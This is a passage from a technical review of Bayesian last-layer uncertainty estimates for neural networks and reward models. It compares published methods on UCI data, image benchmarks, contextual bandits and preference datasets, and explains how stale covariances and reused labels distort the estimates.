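Including g adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to K. With the same λ and τ, as in most of these tests, this expression therefore cannot be smaller for the whole network than for the last layer. The last layer must score at least as well as the whole network, and a model with K = 0, which has no epistemic uncertainty, would score at least as well as the last layer. The comparison favours the version with less uncertainty because it uses the same data to fit the predictions and to score the uncertainty around them.

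### Tests on trained networks

Wilson and colleagues also ran a large set of experiments. To draw a sample from either posterior, they add random noise to the trained weights, then retrain the linearised model until it fits again. The remaining differences between samples represent the uncertainty.

This procedure assumes no noise in the data, so an exact last-layer posterior would have no variance along any feature direction that appears in the training set. Some variance remains in practice because trained features barely vary along many directions, and retraining stops before it removes the added noise there. If the training features have singular value s along a direction, then t steps of size ρ shrink the added noise by a factor of (1 − ρs²)ᵗ. After 100 steps, 37% of the noise remains if ρs² = 0.01, and 99% remains if ρs² = 0.0001. Retraining for longer therefore reduces the variance,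 much as assuming less noise in the data would.

The last layer had the better average log-likelihood on seven of nine UCI tables, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. A search on validation data determined the overall scale of the variance for each method. The test splits were random, so the results do not measure overconfidence in gaps in the training data.

The image results below are AUROCs, which measure how well the variance of the predicted probability separates misclassified or unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones. Each ensemble combines ten separately trained networks.

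| Training images | Mistakes: whole network | Mistakes: last layer | Mistakes: ensemble | Unfamiliar: whole network | Unfamiliar: last layer | Unfamiliar: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
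| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | not run | 0.796 | 0.773 | not run |

Neither linearised posterior is consistently better. On CIFAR-10, the last layer took 34 seconds and the whole network seven and a half minutes.

The test closest to a reward model used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.823 with a Bayesian last layer and 0.842 with a fully Bayesian network. The last-layer method took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. With five runs per method and standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.015, the results are compatible with both no difference and an advantage of nearly 0.05 for the fully Bayesian network. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training data, so performance on unfamiliar text was not measured.

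The choice of score may also hide differences between the posteriors. If v is the variance of the output before the logistic function, the variance of the probability s is roughly

[s(1 − s)]² v

For the same v, a prediction of 50% has about 640 times the variance of a prediction of 99%. Even a method that gave every input the same v would therefore label predictions near 50% as uncertain, and these are the most likely to be wrong. Wilson and colleagues do not compare their methods with such a baseline. For a reward model, v itself matters because it determines which comparisons to collect and how large a penalty to apply.

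### A correction from earlier layers

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that a last-layer posterior is too confident. Their correction, introduced earlier, replaces the gradient g(x) with its least-squares approximation Aφ(x). Substituting this into the linearised network gives

uᵀφ(x) + vᵀg(x) ≈ uᵀφ(x) + vᵀAφ(x) = (u + Aᵀv)ᵀφ(x)

Changes in the earlier weights now act like extra changes in the last layer. If u and v are independent with unit variance, the combined weight vector u + Aᵀv has covariance I + AᵀA. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior variance is

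φ(x)ᵀ[ (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ/σ² ]⁻¹φ(x)

The plain last layer has I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. The whole correction is therefore a wider prior on the same features.

A wider prior matters most where data are scarce. For example, if the correction raises the prior variance along a direction from 1 to 10 and the data contribute a precision of only 0.1 there, the posterior variance rises from 0.91 to 5. If the data contribute a precision of 25, it rises only from 0.038 to 0.040.

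On five UCI datasets, the correction improved the average log-likelihood by 0.29 on Concrete, 0.17 on both Boston and Energy, 0.04 on Power and 0.03 on Wine. The Boston result is fragile. In the main experiment, the method had a negative log-likelihood of 2.62 using 40% of the data, but in a separate experiment it had 2.83 with 30% and 2.79 with 50%, both slightly worse than the plain last layer's 2.78.

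The gains were larger where uncertainty guides decisions. In the wheel bandit, each context is a point in a disc and the system chooses among five actions. One safe action gives a moderate reward everywhere. Outside a radius δ, one of the other four gives a much larger reward, which a system that stops exploring too early will miss. At δ = 0.99, the outer rim is only 2% of the disc. The system uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward for each action from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, expressed as a percentage of the loss from choosing at random.

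Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also trained a model on red wines and measured how well its variance separated red wines from white. The variational last layer in the table is Harrison and colleagues' method, and its bandit scores come from their own paper.

| Test | Plain last layer | Corrected last layer | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel regret, δ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wheel regret, δ = 0.9 | 5.30 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
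| Wheel regret, δ = 0.99 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Red and white wine, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The correction more than halves regret at every δ. The variational last layer does almost as well, even though it includes no gradients from earlier layers. On the hardest wheel, it achieves 92% of the correction's improvement. A last-layer distribution can therefore support good exploration in this problem, and much of the plain version's poor result must come from its prior, its noise setting or the way its features were learned.

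### Why the two papers disagree

With equal priors and noise, a Bayesian last layer cannot have a larger variance than the linearised whole network, so Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues are right that it is more confident. Whether it is too confident depends on the scale of the prior. They give the plain last layer a prior variance of 1 in every direction, and their correction can only add variance. Wilson and colleagues let the prior scale differ between methods, and in seven of their eight image experiments the last layer's scale was 10 to 100 times that of the whole network. On the UCI tables, tuning the variance on validation data would hide any overall shortfall in variance.

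This difference could explain much of the conflict on UCI data. Testing a plain last layer with a tuned prior variance under the same conditions as the correction would settle the question, but neither paper does this. Even if tuning worked as well as the correction in that test, the correction would have a practical advantage in a bandit problem, where the system has to explore before it has representative validation data.

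The two methods also set the noise differently. Wilson and colleagues take the noise to zero and rely on incomplete retraining to leave some variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the noise from validation errors in regression, update it from recent errors in the bandit and fix it at 0.1 for images. The noise level determines how quickly data reduce the variance, so a posterior on the same features can look overconfident in one set-up and not in the other.

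Training may also matter, because it affects the relative sizes of φ and g. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues train their networks with μ-parameterisation, which scales weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths train similarly. In a network trained by another scheme, an equal prior on every weight might not give earlier layers the same share of the variance.

Finally, both papers test whether a CIFAR-10 classifier recognises CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, but they measure uncertainty differently. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use the variance of the output and report an AUROC of 0.62 for the plain last layer and 0.65 for the corrected one. Wilson and colleagues use the variance of the probability, leave out familiar images that the network misclassifies, and report 0.896 for both of their posteriors. The networks also differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but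 the gap is consistent with the second score mostly reflecting how ambiguous the prediction itself is.

### What the gradients can and cannot recover

The correction keeps the same features, so it cannot separate inputs x and x′ when φ(x) = φ(x′). The full gradient g can separate them, because g(x) and g(x′) may still differ.

The example with correctness c and length l shows how much this matters. The network is r = wφ with φ = a₁c + a₂l, and all three weights have a prior variance of 1. The gradient of r with respect to (a₁, a₂) is (wc, wl), which depends on length even when a₂ = 0 and the reward ignores length. As before, 100 unanimous votes favour answers that are one unit more correct and one unit longer, and the new pair differs by (1, −1) in (c, l). The table gives the standard deviation of the new pair's reward difference, with the correction fitted to the training pairs.

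| Feature map | Plain last layer | Corrected last layer | Linearised whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| c alone | 0.49 | 0.55 | 4.85 |
| (c + l)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |

With c alone, the fitted weight w is 3.36. Every training pair has Δφ = 1 and Δg = (3.36, 3.36), so the correction learns that g is always (3.36, 3.36) times φ. For the new pair, the true gradient is (3.36, −3.36), so the correction gets the second entry wrong and treats the pair like the training pairs. The linearised whole network uses the actual gradient, which puts the opposite prediction of −3.36 only about 1.4 standard deviations away, instead of 14.

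Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is accurate only if g lies close to the span of the last-layer features. They prove that the error in the variance is small when the approximation of g is good on both training and new inputs. They also show that a few directions account for most of the variation in their trained networks' gradients, which suggests that a small set of features could be enough. They note that this does not show that the last layer contains those directions. In the example above, the approximation is perfect on the training pairs but fails on the new one.

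A linearised posterior over the whole network can also miss some uncertainty about reward. Suppose length, l, affects the reward only through a path with two weights, p and q, so that it contributes pql. The gradients with respect to p and q are ql and pl, so both are zero when both weights are zero. In that case the linearised posterior, like the last-layer posterior, cannot represent uncertainty about the effect of length. A penalty on the weights pushes those on unused paths towards zero. Both papers linearise around one trained network, so they consider only small changes to that network and may miss a very different solution that fits the data equally well.

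### Separately trained networks

The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so each can learn its own feature map. Differences between their predictions can therefore reflect uncertainty about the features, which a Bayesian last layer omits.

Wilson and colleagues call ensembles the strongest method in their image tests, and their results on unfamiliar images largely support this. The ensemble beat both linearised posteriors on four of the five datasets where they ran it, and on all five when they replaced the variance with mutual information, another measure of disagreement between samples. The results for detecting mistakes were mixed. On SVHN, the ensemble scored 0.847 and the last layer scored 0.915. The ensemble also took almost 48 hours on CIFAR-10, while the last layer took 34 seconds once the network was trained. In the UCI tests of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues,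 an ensemble had a better log-likelihood than the corrected last layer on three of five tables.

Ensemble members that start from different weights can still learn the same features. In the example with correctness and length, a penalty on the weights favours the combined feature (c + l)/√2. If every member learned it, they would all predict a difference of zero for the new pair, and the ensemble would appear certain. The linearised network would do better in that case, with its standard deviation of 3.91.

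### A Bayesian layer before the output

In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to variational last layers, that a distribution over a linear output layer cannot represent uncertainty passing through a nonlinear layer. The output is always Gaussian, and a classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features.

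One alternative makes the last hidden layer Bayesian and keeps the output weights fixed. Each hidden unit then computes a random number z and outputs max(0, z), whose distribution can be far from Gaussian. For example, if z is Gaussian with mean −2 and variance 1, the unit is active only 2.3% of the time, and its output has a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.075. The chance that the output exceeds 1 is about 1 in 740. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, it would be about 10⁻³⁹.

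Thompson and colleagues calculate the exact distribution using characteristic functions, E[exp(itX)], which fully determine the distribution of a random variable X. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their individual characteristic functions. They derive a formula for the effect of the ReLU, scale each hidden unit by its output weight, multiply the resulting characteristic functions together, and convert the product back into a probability density. Training needs no random sampling, but the method assumes that the hidden units are independent.

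On French motor insurance claims, which include a few very large ones, the method's test log-likelihood was higher than a variational last layer's by a median of 0.115 per claim. Among eight methods tested on eight UCI datasets, an ensemble had the best average rank at 2.63, the method averaged 2.75, and the variational last layer came last at 6.88.

Thompson and colleagues' UCI scores for the variational last layer are hard to reconcile with those from Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues. The negative log-likelihood on Power is 4.17 in one paper and 2.78 in the other, and on Boston it is 3.21 and 2.75. Thompson and colleagues use a network that also predicts the noise level for each input, and their variational results vary widely between splits on some datasets. Implementation appears to matter as much here as which layer is Bayesian.

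Their image tests show the same sensitivity. They trained different output networks on frozen features from a large image classifier and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last-layer Laplace approximation had an error of 1.3% on CIFAR-10, the best of nine methods, and 29.3% on CIFAR-100, the worst by far. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.7%, so overconfidence could account for at most 18.3 percentage points of that error. The posterior must have been too uncertain about many images, whereas Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues aimed to correct overconfidence. The exact Bayesian layer had the lowest error on CIFAR-100, at 3.1%, but its 2.5% error on CIFAR-10 was barely better than that of the same network without random weights.

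An ensemble did poorly in this test, with an error of 8.4% on CIFAR-100, but its members shared the same frozen features and could differ only in how they used them. The exact Bayesian layer has a similar limit because it sits on a network with fixed weights. If that network maps two answers to the same feature vector, the layer gives them the same reward for every setting of its own weights.

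## Bandit experiments and the stale posterior after features are retrained

The networks compared so far had finished training before researchers measured their uncertainty. In active learning, developers retrain the network as new data arrive. Each retraining changes the features, but the last-layer posterior is still based on the old ones until someone updates it.

### Two features change places

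The earlier model has two features, formality and length, and λ = 1. Annotators compare 100 pairs of answers that differ by one unit of formality and have the same length. They prefer the more formal answer 60 times. The fitted weights are about (0.39, 0), and the covariance H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries of about 0.04 and 1. The data largely determine the weight on formality but provide no information about the weight on length.

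Suppose retraining swaps the two features, putting length first and formality second, and swaps the last layer's weights to match. Every answer's reward, the training loss and any penalty on large weights stay the same, so nothing in training favours either order. But if the developer keeps the old covariance, the entry of 0.04 now applies to length and the entry of 1 to formality. The standard deviation for a one-unit difference in formality, which annotators have judged 100 times, rises from 0.2 to 1, while that for a one-unit difference in length, which nobody has judged, falls from 1 to 0.2. A system that buys labels for the most uncertain pairs would pay for more comparisons of formality and none of length. Test accuracy would not reveal the error, because the predictions are unchanged.

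A full swap is an extreme case. If retraining rotates the two features by 10 degrees, the old covariance gives a variance of 0.07 for formality and 0.97 for length. At 30 degrees the variances are 0.28 and 0.76. Small changes therefore mostly inflate the uncertainty about whatever was well estimated from the data, and only larger ones cause serious overconfidence about length.

Adding new data to the old statistics creates another problem. Suppose annotators judge 100 more pairs of the same kind after the swap, with the same result. Each batch adds about 24 to the precision of whichever coordinate held formality at the time, so H becomes roughly diag(25, 25). The variance for length is then 0.04, even though the data still include no comparisons of length.

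### Thompson sampling

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in contextual bandits, such as the wheel bandit from the previous section. The system observes the reward only for the action it picks, so it has to try uncertain actions often enough to find the good ones without wasting many steps on bad ones.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, balances exploration and exploitation by drawing at random from the posterior. With a Bayesian last layer, each action has its own weights and a posterior over them, so the system draws one weight vector per action and multiplies each by φ(x) to get the rewards it compares.

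Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Thompson sampling chooses the second action about 16% of the time, so the system soon learns whether it is really worse. If a stale covariance shrinks the second action's standard deviation to 0.1, the system chooses it only about once in 5,000 steps and rarely collects the data that would correct the mistake.

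Because of this feedback, Riquelme and colleagues warn against judging an approximate posterior in a bandit problem by how closely it matches the exact posterior for the same data. A system that keeps choosing one poor action collects plenty of data about it. The system's approximate posterior may then agree well with the exact one, but only after the system has lost much reward.

### Recomputing from stored data

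Riquelme and colleagues avoided a stale posterior by recomputing it from all past data after each network update. They also tried storing a limited amount of data, but abandoned this when they saw signs of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on recent examples loses what it learned from earlier ones.

The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives regret on five problems, averaged over 50 runs, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The researchers guessed each method's settings in advance because real bandit problems rarely allow tuning.

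| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, always takes the best prediction | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Variational distribution over all weights | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Ensemble of networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Bayesian regression on raw inputs | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |

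The last layer beat the plain network on three of the five problems, but the ensemble beat the last layer on four. Plain Bayesian regression, which learns no features, did best on two and had the best average rank of these methods over the whole set of problems. The last layer's clearest win was on the wheel bandit, which has a rare high-reward rim. Its regret there was almost a tenth of the plain network's and the ensemble's. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's networks mostly agreed, so the ensemble kept choosing the safe action.

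The variational method's poor results support keeping the last layer separate. Riquelme and colleagues attribute them to slow training, since the system has to act before the distribution over the weights has settled. They tested this on a linear model, where an exact formula gives the best approximation of this type. Variational training always did worse than the formula, and the number of training steps affected the results far more than the approximation did. A last-layer posterior avoids this delay because the system solves for it exactly each time.

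Recomputing adds little computation if retraining is infrequent. By default, each network update in the experiments used at least 20 batches of 512 examples, or 10,240 forward and backward passes. One forward pass over a few thousand stored examples adds little to that. The added computation becomes a problem when the network changes at every step. Over 5,000 steps, recomputing every time takes about 12.5 million forward passes, while recomputing every 400 steps takes about 31,000.

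### Matching the old variances

Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, wanted to train the network at every step while storing only 100 examples per action. They first checked whether the features change enough during training to matter. In theory, the features of an extremely wide network barely change, because the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs, stays constant. They tracked this kernel for two fixed inputs in networks with 50 to 1,024 hidden units. It changed for a significant part of training at every width, though less in the wider networks. This is indirect evidence about the last layer, since the kernel includes the gradients of all layers. The kernel can also miss changes that matter, because it stays the same when the hidden units are reordered,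 as in the swap.

Their remedy, likelihood matching, looks for a new covariance that gives the stored examples the same variances as before. For each action, let φⱼ be the new features of stored example j, and let vⱼ be the variance that the old covariance gave it under the old features. The method chooses a matrix S to minimise

Σ (φⱼᵀSφⱼ − vⱼ)², where S has no negative eigenvalues

The entries of S appear linearly inside the brackets, so this is a least-squares problem with one constraint, known as a semidefinite program. At each step, Nabati and colleagues make one round of gradient updates to S instead of solving the problem fully. They use the same batch of examples that trains the network, and remove any negative eigenvalues from S. They then run a new regression on the stored examples, with S as the prior covariance and the network's last-layer weights as the prior mean.

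In the swap example, matching corrects only one of the two variances. The stored pairs all differ in formality, so their new feature difference is (0, 1) and their old variance is 0.04. Matching therefore sets the second diagonal entry of S to 0.04. No stored pair differs in length, so gradient updates that start from the old covariance leave the first entry at its stale value, also 0.04, which understates the uncertainty about length. The same problem can arise in the real experiments, because with 50 features S has 1,275 separate entries, and 100 stored examples give only 100 equations.

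Matching needs inputs but no labels, so a developer could fill the gap with unlabelled pairs. A few pairs that differ in length, and in both attributes at once, would recover the correct covariance in this example. Nabati and colleagues did not test this.

The published pseudocode also appears to count data more than once. The matrix it passes to the matching step already includes the stored examples, and the algorithm then adds them again. Repeating this at each step would shrink the variance too quickly, although the released code may differ.

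### When matching is justified

Likelihood matching assumes that every version of the features can express the reward. In other words, for each feature map that training produces, there must be some set of last-layer weights that gives the correct expected reward. An earlier version of the work, Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, describes a case in which matching is exact. The features are linear functions of the raw input, every version expresses the reward exactly, and the relevant matrices are invertible. The new features are then a linear function of the old ones, φ_new = Aφ_old, and the correct covariance is

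Σ_new = (A⁻¹)ᵀ Σ_old A⁻¹

For the swap, A exchanges the two coordinates and the formula gives diag(1, 0.04), which is correct. Zahavy and Mannor acknowledge that these conditions may be unrealistic. Nabati and colleagues relax the main one by allowing each version a small error, but say that even the relaxed condition may be too strong in practice.

The assumption fails if the old features merge inputs that people would rate differently. In the earlier example with correctness c and length l, the feature (c + l)/√2 gives zero variance to a pair in which one answer is more correct and the other is longer. Suppose retraining separates the two attributes. Recomputing from the stored comparisons then gives this pair a variance of 2, because those comparisons don't distinguish the attributes. Matching the old variance would instead set it to zero, a false certainty, even though the new features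 can represent the uncertainty. Adding unlabelled pairs therefore helps only where the old features were good enough.

The risk is greatest early in training, when the features have had little data to learn from.

### Results on eleven datasets

Nabati and colleagues compared versions of the method on ten tabular datasets and a set of Amazon phone reviews, averaging over 10 runs of 5,000 steps. A score of 0 matches choosing at random, and 1 matches the best method tested on that dataset. The table gives the average and median over all eleven datasets and shows three of them separately.

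| Treatment of old data | Average | Median | Census | Epileptic | Scania Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything and recompute | 0.914 | 0.970 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Limited store, match variances | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.745 |
| Limited store, keep old statistics unadjusted | 0.832 | 0.941 | 0.863 | 0.589 | 0.259 |
| Limited store, carry over only the mean | 0.572 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.562 | −0.344 |
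| Limited store, carry over nothing | 0.588 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.504 | −0.050 |

Keeping a stale covariance was much better than discarding it. Even in the wrong coordinates, the old matrix roughly records how much data each action has, and without it the system explores from scratch. On Statlog, regret jumped after each retraining in a version that retrained every 400 steps and carried nothing over. Carrying over only the mean did not help, so the missing information was in the covariance.

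Matching beat the unadjusted statistics on all eleven datasets, but Scania Trucks accounts for just over half of the average gain. A random policy on that dataset already earns 4,663 of a possible 5,000 rewards, so the 0.486 difference in score amounts to at most 164 rewards. On Epileptic, where learned features evidently matter because plain regression on the raw inputs scored only 0.282, matching scored almost a third lower than full storage.

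The near tie between matching and recomputing does not show that the two posteriors are equally good. The full-storage version trained its network only once every 400 steps, to save computation, while the matching version trained at every step. Fresher features may have made up for the matching version's less accurate covariance.

Methods that treat more of the network as uncertain can also have stale statistics. Nabati and colleagues tested two, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, which use the whole network's gradients as features and rely on the wide-network theory to avoid recomputing them. They averaged 0.556 and 0.581 on the ten tabular datasets. Nabati and colleagues attribute these results to how difficult it is to explore in so many dimensions, but the drifting kernel could also have contributed.

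### The same labels used twice

Recomputing the posterior puts it in the right coordinates, but does not correct for having trained the features on the same labels. The regression formulas assume that φ was fixed before the labels arrived. If the network has adapted its features to the labels, they will seem to support those features more strongly than they should.

Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs by flipping a coin. A large enough network can memorise the results by learning a feature that is one unit higher for whichever answer won. All 100 votes then agree with the feature, and the last layer fits a weight of 3.36 with a standard deviation of 0.49, as in the earlier example. That is almost seven standard deviations from zero, although the votes contain no information about which answer is better. If the feature had been chosen before the votes, about half of them would agree with it,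 and the weight would be near zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. Recomputing the posterior from stored data would not reveal the problem, because it passes the same pairs through the same feature.

A developer could avoid double-counting the comparisons by training the features on some of them and computing the posterior from the rest. If the network trained on 50 pairs, the other 50 would split about evenly for and against the feature, giving a weight near zero with a standard deviation of 0.27. Both steps would have less data, and the posterior would still omit uncertainty about the features because it treats them as exactly known.

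Riquelme and colleagues say of the Bayesian last layer that "in some sense, it knows what it knows". This is true of the last layer's weights when the features are given, but using the same labels to train the features and to fit the last layer can make even those weights look too certain.

### Frozen features in preference learning

Freezing the feature map prevents a stale posterior. Das and colleagues assume a "known and fixed" feature map, so they can compute the feature difference z for every candidate pair once and store it. In each batch of the practical version of their method, they score every pair by zᵀV⁻¹z, ask annotators about the highest-scoring pairs, take a gradient step on the last-layer weights, and add zzᵀ to V for each new pair. V stays current because the features used to compute its earlier terms never change.

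The labels do not affect V either, because this version omits the factor s(1 − s). A developer could therefore choose the whole sequence of pairs before anyone votes. This removes the double use of labels from the variance, but it also prevents the system from prioritizing pairs where the early votes were surprising.

Das and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons, provided that the true reward is linear in the fixed features. In a test with the language model Gemma-2B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained one reward model on 2,000 pairs chosen by their method and another on random pairs. The policy trained on the first won 60% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model that they also used to build the training set. But if the pretrained features lack something that matters to people,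 the proof does not apply, and collecting more comparisons will not add the missing feature.

### Partial retraining

Cercola and colleagues describe their reward model as a small Bayesian head on a frozen language model. In their language-model experiment, though, they also trained the last two layers, about 6 million parameters, and updated the model after every 200 comparisons. They used 1,400 comparisons, so the features changed about seven times.

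They apply the Laplace approximation after training, and note that computing the Hessian takes a full pass over a dataset that keeps growing. This suggests that they recompute it at each update. If so, the posterior always matches the current features, and between updates it lacks only the latest votes, up to 200 of them. The labels are still used twice, and the effect could be severe with thousands of trainable parameters for every vote.

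Cercola and colleagues' results do not show how good the uncertainty estimates are. A setting α controls how the system picks the second answer in each pair, from uncertainty alone at α = 0 to predicted strength alone at α = 1. With 1,400 comparisons, test accuracy over three runs was 59.6% at α = 0, 59.3% at α = 1 and 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, it was 58.7% at α = 0, 63.5% at α = 1 and 54.9% for random pairs. Cercola and colleagues say α = 1 did better because exploration matters less once the model has more data. But accuracy for random pairs fell with 2.5 times as much data, so chance differences between runs are clearly large. α = 1 would also have an advantage if the variance had become less reliable as the features changed.

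Starting afresh with each batch can work if the system only needs to compare a few current answers. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a bonus for unusual answers. The bonus is hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is an average of the model's last-layer features over the answer, and Σ is built from the group of answers to the same problem. They discard Σ after each batch, so it never describes old features, but the bonus also takes no account of answers from earlier batches. On a set of competition problems, the model trained with the bonus solved as many with 80 attempts as a model trained without it solved with 256. Carrying nothing over did badly in the bandit experiments, where the system needed a lasting record of which actions it had tried. In the language-model training, the bonus only has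 to spread out the answers within a group, and a separate check determines whether each is correct.

### How far fine-tuning moves a reward model's features

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on preference labels from a smaller model, then compared its internal features with those of the original model using two standard similarity measures, CKA and CCA. The features changed most in the middle and final layers, and a Bayesian last layer takes its features from the final layer.

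Neither CKA nor CCA is a complete test for a stale posterior. CKA does not change when the features are rotated, and CCA does not change under any invertible linear map, so neither would detect the swap. A clear difference in CCA does show that no linear map turns the old features into the new ones exactly. The old covariance then cannot be converted exactly, and the developer has to go back to the data. The measurements also compare the start of training with the end, so they do not show how far the features move between two rounds of labelling.

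Le and colleagues also tested a compromise between freezing the features and retraining them freely. Their method, called anchoring, penalizes the squared distance between the new final-layer features and the original ones. They trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, and tested on it and two other datasets.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
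|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| With anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

The best results came from the weakest of three penalties, which let the features move a moderate amount. To see what the features contained, Le and colleagues froze them and trained a new linear layer on human labels from HelpSteer3. This layer was more accurate with the anchored features than with the ordinary ones, by 4.1 percentage points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. Different training runs on the same data thus produced features that differed in how well a linear layer could use them to express people's preferences, which is evidence against the assumption behind likelihood matching.

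Le and colleagues did not use a Bayesian last layer, but a penalty of this kind could also keep an old posterior usable for longer if developers anchored each new version of the features to the previous one. If an input's feature vector moves by a distance δ, the standard deviation of its reward under the old covariance changes by at most δ/√λ. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the change is at most 0.1. But small changes add up across the features of a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 final features, so an average squared change of 0.01 per feature moves the vector by 6.4. A developer who wants to reuse an old covariance would therefore need to measure how far the whole vector, or the feature differences between pairs, have moved, and recompute the posterior when that distance is large compared with √λ.

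## Studies of reward models on test comparisons and under optimisation

Developers can check a reward model's uncertainty against human votes on a fixed set of answers. They can also let a policy search for high-scoring answers and see whether the uncertainty rises where the learned reward is wrong. This second test is harder because the policy determines which answers the reward model scores.

### Four methods on the same comparisons

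*RewardUQ* compares a Bayesian last layer with three other methods on a fixed set of comparisons. The first puts 20 small networks on top of the same frozen features and measures how much they disagree. The second trains eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the language model's internal layers. The third fine-tunes the whole language model, calculates the reward from how much fine-tuning raises an answer's probability, and applies dropout just before the final layer.

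The methods start from generic Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method then learns from one of three further datasets of 62,000, 77,000 or 273,000 comparisons. The test is RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of each that the model makes confidently. The score is

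CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, 600 of them confidently, and makes 60 of its 200 mistakes confidently. It scores 0.71 − 0.17 = 0.55. At this accuracy, one confident mistake cancels about 2.3 confident correct predictions.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, although the 20 small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. Its score depended heavily on its features. It did well on Skywork features, but on generic Qwen3 features it scored below the two methods that also train the backbone, the layers that produce the features. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from generic language models, would have done better with features already trained for reward modelling.

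This result does not show that the Bayesian last layer lacked only uncertainty about its features. The dropout method also beat the Bayesian last layer on generic features, but it adds randomness only just before the final layer and uses a single set of backbone weights, so its advantage must come largely from training the features. The score also combines accuracy with uncertainty, and Skywork features raised accuracy as well.

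The last layer's variance is incomplete even when good features come from another source. The precision matrix H includes only the comparisons used to fit the last layer, so it does not measure how well the earlier 26 million pairs determined the features or what those pairs left out.

### Intervals for answers and for differences

*RewardUQ* gives each answer its own interval, r ± κu, where r is the predicted reward, u its standard deviation and κ a chosen multiplier. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap, which requires

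|r(a) − r(b)| > κ(u(a) + u(b))

The standard deviation of the difference is never larger than u(a) + u(b), and it can be much smaller. In the example of formality and length, the two answers are equally long and all sixteen votes favour the formal one. The predicted difference is 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.61, which puts it more than three standard deviations from zero. The answers' separate standard deviations are larger, at 1.17 and 1.00, because both include the same uncertainty about length. With κ = 2, the intervals therefore overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident.

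The experiments with the Bayesian last layer use κ = 0.5, which would separate these two intervals. But this smaller multiplier applies to every pair, so when two answers share no uncertainty that would cancel out, a difference of little more than half a standard deviation can count as confident.

When feature collapse gives two answers the same feature vector, the last-layer posterior puts the difference between their rewards at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The pair still counts as unconfident, because the two reward intervals are identical and therefore overlap. *RewardUQ* treats a tie as an incorrect prediction, so the pair lowers the model's accuracy but never appears as a confident mistake. To detect feature collapse, a developer would need the variance of the difference, ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ, which these intervals leave out.

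### What calibration on a fixed test set leaves untested

All four methods were reasonably well calibrated on RewardBench. For most models, predicted preferences differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The bounds on those preferences missed by less than 4 points, but this measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that bounded every preference between 0% and 100% would have no error on this measure.

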